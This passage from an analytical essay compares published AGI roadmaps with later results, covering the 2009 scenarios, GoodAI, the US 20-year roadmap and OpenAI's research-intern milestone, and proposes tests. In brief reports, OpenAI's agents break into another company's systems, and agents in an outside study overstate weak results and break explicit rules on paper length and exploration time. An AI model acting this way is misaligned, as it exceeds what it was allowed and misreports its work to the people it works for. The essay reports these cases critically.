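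An approach that looks like a dead end can later become promising. Many researchers had given up on neural networks by the 1970s, but the approach succeeded decades later with more data, faster computers and better training methods. A rule that permanently ended this research would have been a serious mistake, even if it was reasonable to spend less on it at the time.

Research groups seldom write rules like this. A group that has spent ten years on one design may have no other work to move to, and its funders may not want to admit a loss. Vague goals make failure hard to establish. A group can also change the design slightly and argue that the old results no longer count, so the rule has to say which changes would reset the deadline. Goertzel and Wigmore expect an unfinished AGI to perform badly, which gives groups a respectable scientific reason to carry on despite poor results. Even in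 medicine, where stopping rules are routine, most of the trials that Walter and colleagues examined had not specified one for futility.

It is hard to find an AGI project that published a condition for abandoning its work and later acted on it. GoodAI listed ways its plan might fail but didn't say which of them would lead it to abandon the plan. Yamakawa's brain-based roadmap has milestones but no stated consequence for missing them.

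OpenAI's decision to close its robotics team comes closer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led that work, explained in 2021 that a shortage of data was holding robotics back, while the company's methods made rapid progress wherever data was plentiful. His argument that robotics took more resources for each gain was probably sound, but OpenAI made it after the decision. If OpenAI had published a threshold when the team began, outsiders could have checked whether robotics had fallen short of it or the company had just found something it preferred to work on.

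## Judging a roadmap by its results

A published roadmap gives outsiders something to check, which they lacked when OpenAI closed its robotics team, and several roadmaps are now old enough to judge. Five questions cover most of what a judge needs to know:

1. Has anyone reached the milestones?
2. Did they come in the expected order?
3. Did the systems that reached them have the general ability the milestones stood for?
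4. Did anyone use the plan to direct their work?
5. Did the planners change the terms afterwards?

The answers to the first and third questions can differ, as they did when Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else. The answers to the first and fourth can also differ. If people reach a milestone without having heard of the plan, the planners forecast well, but their plan didn't help anyone reach it.

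### The 2009 scenarios today

Adams and colleagues set no pass marks for their seven scenarios, so a judge has to decide how strictly to read them. In this table, "partly met" means that systems have done a substantial part of what the scenario requires. "Not met" means only that no pass is well documented, so some systems might succeed if someone tested them. The evidence on language models comes mainly from the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 in 2025 and from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

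| Scenario | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Partly met | Astra learned unfamiliar games, usually in fewer actions than people, but they were simple and turn-based. The scenario extends to fast three-dimensional games with sound. |
| Virtual preschool | Not testable as written | The system must behave "qualitatively" like a young child, with no agreed preschool or score. |
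| Robot preschool | Not testable as written | The same vague standard applies, though testers could run some of the individual tasks. |
| Reading comprehension | Partly met | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, but only four points out of ten for visual processing, which picture books need. |
| Story and scene comprehension | Partly met | Models can turn text into video and describe video in words. There is no standard comparison with children, which the scenario called for. |
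| School | Not met | Models know the subjects, but there is no documented case of one learning alongside a real class. |
| Wozniak test | Not met | There is no documented pass in the homes of people unconnected with the robot's developers. |

Reading comprehension is the closest to being met. Models newer than GPT-5 may well cope with picture books, and a judge who cared only about passing the children's tests could reasonably mark it as met already. But Adams and colleagues wanted a system to work through the curriculum with each task new to it, and a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about the material before the first lesson.

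The same difficulty affects the school scenario. In one sample task, the student starts with basic concepts such as numbers and variables, then shows progress by learning the techniques in a textbook. A model that could solve every problem on the first day would show no progress. The scenario also includes measures that ordinary benchmarks don't, such as what the other students think of the system and whether its presence helps them learn.

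Some of the preschool tasks would be poor milestones even with a proper score. In one, a teacher moves the robot's body into a pose, and the robot must stand up normally and then return to the pose. Factory robots have long been able to record a position and go back to it, so a pass would be weak evidence of general intelligence. The task about remembering unusual rewards has a different fault. A robot with a perfect recording of its day would fail, because it would remember every moment equally well.

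Machines have gained abilities in a very different order from children. Adams and colleagues estimated that a 10-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. GPT-5 got full marks on a mathematics scale that includes calculus, but the coffee test remains unsolved. Adams and colleagues were wise not to impose an official order.

It is less clear whether the milestones brought general ability. Astra is a single model that can play unfamiliar games and do advanced mathematics, which is better evidence of generality than success by a program built only for games. But it completed less than half of the business workflows on AutomationBench, so its success in unfamiliar games hasn't made it reliable at office work.

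In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice called the roadmap a much better guide to AGI progress than forecasts had been, though they thought the amount of true progress was debatable. Some of the most impressive advances of the previous decade had come in video-game learning, reading and school-level tasks, which by their count made up over half of the roadmap. The comparison with forecasts is too favorable to the roadmap, because forecasts can miss their dates and the 2009 scenarios had none. A more modest success is that the participants picked several subjects in which machines later improved a great deal.

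There is little sign that the companies behind these advances took their direction from the workshop. The next step was to write a long list of tasks with a measure for each. For video games, Adams and colleagues imagined a community that would create the tests and publish the scores online. The organisers were disappointed with the roadmap. Its scenarios, without a full list of tasks or scores, gave other researchers little to follow.

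The terms have at least stayed the same, so they can still be applied, except for the percentage scale. That scale requires good results on tasks from several scenarios, and most of those tasks don't exist.

### GoodAI's change of plan

GoodAI's framework treated intelligence as a search that learned skills make easier. In 2016, *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, by Rosa and Feyereisl, described a roadmap that would cover every skill a human-level machine needs. Each task the system couldn't yet do would define a research problem, which the team could solve by changing either the architecture or what it taught the system beforehand. GoodAI changed this plan within five years.

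They also proposed an AI Roadmap Institute, which would restate different research groups' plans in common terms that didn't depend on any group's design. It would also mark where the roadmaps branched and converged, and point out stages that nobody had solved. This could have helped with the disagreements in Knoxville.

As an example, Rosa and Feyereisl compared GoodAI's "School for AI" with CommAI-env, the training environment from Mikolov and colleagues' language-based plan. Both start with tasks that are very simple for people and gradually get harder, but only GoodAI's school has a visual world.

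Rosa and Feyereisl suspected that a world of pure language would make it harder to compare tasks and measure their difficulty. A learner with experience of a physical world will tend to give words the meanings people do, while one that has only read messages could represent the world quite differently. They left open how much a system must perceive before it can understand language. Text-only language models have since become fluent, which answers part of that question.

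The institute was supposed to do this kind of analysis every day. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* divides roadmaps into those for building general AI and those for keeping humanity safe during and after its arrival. The institute's published work is mostly about safety. Two of the three publications listed in GoodAI's *Proposals* are about an AI race, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe the institute's own roadmap as a flow chart of possible futures. The plan to put many technical roadmaps into one form seems to have produced little beyond the sample.

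GoodAI published its own ordered list of skills in 2017. It had one map for open problems and another for known or proposed solutions, and the company promised to update both as it worked toward the milestones. GoodAI's *Roadmap* now files that list under "previous". The plan for 2021 and 2022 has four research areas instead:

- *Learning to learn* means finding a better method of learning instead of using one that people designed.
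- *Lifelong learning* means gaining new skills without losing old ones, and using the old skills to learn faster.
- *Open-endedness* means that the system explores and invents its own goals.
- *Generalisation* means coping with tasks unlike those it trained on.

All four contribute to a design called Badger, which GoodAI (2021) describes as an agent made of many small modules. In the main version, the modules all process information by the same rule, but each has its own memory. Training has two loops. In the outer loop, engineers use ordinary methods to search for a rule that makes the whole group good at learning. In the inner loop, the modules learn new tasks by passing messages and updating their memories. GoodAI hoped to eventually leave the inner loop running indefinitely.

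Engineers would therefore no longer list the skills and teach them in order. GoodAI did not separately explain why it dropped the 2017 list, but its new plan includes two reasons that apply to it. First, any fixed set of tasks will eventually run out, or at least run out of tasks hard enough to be useful. Second, features that systems learned for themselves had worked well in computer vision, so GoodAI hoped that an automated search would also find a better learning method than people could design.

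GoodAI still wanted to train the finished agent on a long, gradual curriculum that would lead to human-level skills. It also distinguished skills that are permanent parts of other skills from those that are tools for learning, such as reading. If a permanent part disappears, the skills that depend on it break, but a cook who learned a recipe from a book can still make the dish after losing the ability to read. A functional map that uses the same arrow for both relationships will make the finished system look more fragile than it is.

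The new plan is harder to judge than the old one. GoodAI wanted the agent to improve steadily at new tasks without getting dramatically worse at familiar ones, but set no numbers or dates for either goal. It was pursuing six versions of Badger at once and acknowledged some of their problems. In one, every module compares itself with every other, so ten times as many modules require a hundred times the computation. GoodAI also funded outside researchers, including Tomas Mikolov, the lead author of the rival language-based roadmap.

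GoodAI had warned that its agenda might change again. By January 2022, it was writing about why it studied social learning among many agents and had announced a workshop on collective learning in nature and machines. Its roadmap page lists no plan after 2021/22.

GoodAI's change of plan was reasonable, since the company kept its goal of general AI and published both plans. But the 2021 plan doesn't list which skills from the 2017 plan the company had achieved, attempted or given up. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether GoodAI abandoned the 2017 list because it didn't work or because Badger looked more promising.

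### The 20-year American roadmap

In August 2019, Gil and Selman published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, a plan with much broader support. Gil was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, and Selman was about to succeed her. Ninety-one researchers took part in three workshops, and more than 500 people attended a public meeting about a draft.

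The participants set goals for 2040, with milestones after 5, 10 and 15 years. The five-year milestones were due in 2024, and the table lists one from each of five areas.

| Area | Five-year milestone | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Developers can build a system by choosing and configuring ready-made components | Probably met. Developers routinely combine a language model with search and a database. |
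| Memory | Systems retrieve knowledge across tasks and keep track of how uncertain it is | Partly met. Models retrieve a great deal, but they still state invented facts with confidence. |
| Self-maintenance | At least 20 percent of maintenance and extensions happen through users' interaction with the system | Not testable as written. There is no rule for counting a change. |
| Adaptation | Systems extend their original knowledge and behaviour to fit a particular environment | Partly met. Models adapt during a session, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing what it learned. |
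| Social cognition | Systems take social norms into account when pursuing goals | Partly met. Chatbots are usually polite, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. |

The number in the self-maintenance milestone counts changes regardless of how much ability each one adds, so the milestone is less precise than it looks next to the others. Suppose a user teaches a model 50 preferences in conversation while engineers retrain it once. The user made 98 percent of the changes, but nearly all of the model's new ability came from the retraining. The ten-year milestone raises the figure to 80 percent and has the same fault.

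Progress hasn't followed the planned order here either. One 15-year milestone is for systems to handle unexpected situations by reasoning from first principles, analogies and causes. Astra's success in unfamiliar games looks like an early step toward that, about eight years before the target date, while parts of the five-year memory milestone are overdue. Another 15-year milestone is for memory systems to clearly distinguish real memories from plausible reconstructions and imaginings. This is close to the problem now called hallucination, which the participants deserve credit for anticipating.

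Gil and Selman's forecast about general intelligence has held up less well. They wrote that even after 20 years "AI systems will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". The 20 years end in 2039, so nobody can say yet that they were wrong. But by 2026 some academics were arguing that AI already had general intelligence, and most people who disagree wouldn't expect it to still be far off in 2039. Gil and Selman didn't define general intelligence precisely enough to settle the matter.

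The forecast also fits poorly with the participants' own goals. By 2040, they wanted systems that had a lifetime of organised memories and could keep learning for years with little human help, reason in complex environments and behave well around others. A system that did all of this would meet many people's definition of AGI. The participants may have meant these goals for separate systems, or may not have expected to reach them.

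Gil and Selman used the roadmap mainly to argue for public money. They said industry was driven largely by practical, near-term solutions and warned that its applications would bring only limited innovation unless someone answered the foundational questions. They wanted national research centres, each with about 100 faculty, 200 engineers, 500 students and a decade of funding. But companies produced most of the large language models that have since changed the field. Anyone judging whether the roadmap directed any work would have to compare these requests with later federal budgets, and even a close match wouldn't prove that the roadmap caused the spending.

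### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's roadmap is still in progress and has two dated milestones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same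 weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system "can" carry out three-day tasks whether it completes one in 20 or 19 in 20. The definition also doesn't limit how much direction a person may give. An intern who asks one question and an intern whose supervisor rewrites the work every evening are both working under human direction.

OpenAI supported its claim with data from its own staff, and the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added more:

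| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| The same at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed on their own | Not stated | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed on their own | Not stated | 35%, up from 13% in March |
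| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person had to intervene | More than half | Not stated |

The spending figures measure how much researchers use the agents. OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in August, and a record number of experiments per experimenter. One team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. This is good evidence that the agents are useful, but a laboratory could run twice as many experiments without learning more. OpenAI acknowledges that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers, and that it has much more computing power than in 2025.

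The success rates are closer to what the milestone requires, but they have three weaknesses. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and in the September report it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and the outcome of 400 is uncertain. If 360 of the other 600 succeed, the reported rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 76 percent. OpenAI doesn't say in the report's main text how many tasks it left out.

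Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large because success varies so much by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If monitoring grew from 20 to 40 percent of the tasks and coding made up the rest, overall success would rise from 36 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. (The two proportions are invented.)

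The headline figures only cover tasks of up to about one working day, while the milestone refers to tasks that take a few days. If a three-day task were like three 8-hour tasks in a row, an agent completing each one unaided at the October rate of 35 percent would finish all three about 4 percent of the time. Human direction would raise that figure, perhaps a great deal, but OpenAI would have to show how much of the agent's work the direction replaced.

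Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is probably the most favourable comparison with a human assistant, but it measures preference, and the respondents worked for the company that built the model.

Better models would be the most direct sign that agents speed up research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)* reports OpenAI's estimate that leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is modest and the periods differ, so any acceleration is hard to see so far.

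### An outside test of AI research

The best independent evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

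Both authors confidently rejected the agents' work, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.

They were also poor at noticing failure and changing course. The agents asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their model budget, and finished with hours to spare. They also broke explicit rules on the length of the paper and on how long to spend exploring.

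Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and got similar results. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Neither problem seems serious enough to dismiss such low scores, but they leave plenty of doubt about how agents would do on other questions.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents open-ended questions, while OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks under a person's direction, and OpenAI may have used newer models. The agents' success with the engineering somewhat supports the claim, but their failure to follow simple instructions counts against it, since a supervisor needs an intern to do at least that. On the evidence so far, OpenAI probably has a system that deserves to be called a research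 intern for some kinds of task, but outsiders can't confirm that it meets the company's own definition across research in general.

To confirm the claim, an outside judge would need:

- the exact version of the system and its harness
- a required success rate, and a rule for how much help a person may give
- a random sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had to do, including those they chose not to give to an agent
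- a record of every intervention, and of every task whose outcome was uncertain
- results from human interns on some of the same tasks
- graders who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work

With 200 tasks and a success rate near 60 percent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, which is precise enough to tell a useful intern from an unreliable one. At least 50 of the tasks should take a person two days or more, because the definition includes tasks of that length and the published figures are least informative about them.

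### The automated researcher due in 2028

The second milestone, an automated AI researcher, is much more demanding and even less precise. OpenAI describes it as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but it hasn't published a test or a pass mark.

The November report gives some idea of the distance. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named, while models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

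Researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas deserve attention, and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. This closely matches what Kirgis and colleagues found. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If agents do catch up, they should propose more of the ideas behind each new model. OpenAI could track this by turning its informal interviews into a regular survey with fixed questions.

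OpenAI still has time to publish a test before the system exists. Kirgis and colleagues' method would suit this milestone much better than ordinary peer review, because a company could submit a hundred papers for review and announce only the three that were accepted. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

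A larger version might use 20 unpublished papers. For each one, the system and a separate human team would work on the same question, and the original authors would review both results without knowing which was which. At $3,000 per paper, model use would cost $60,000, less than one of OpenAI's heaviest users spent on agents in three days that October. The human teams would cost far more, and OpenAI would have to agree in advance that it had missed the milestone if the system lost to them.
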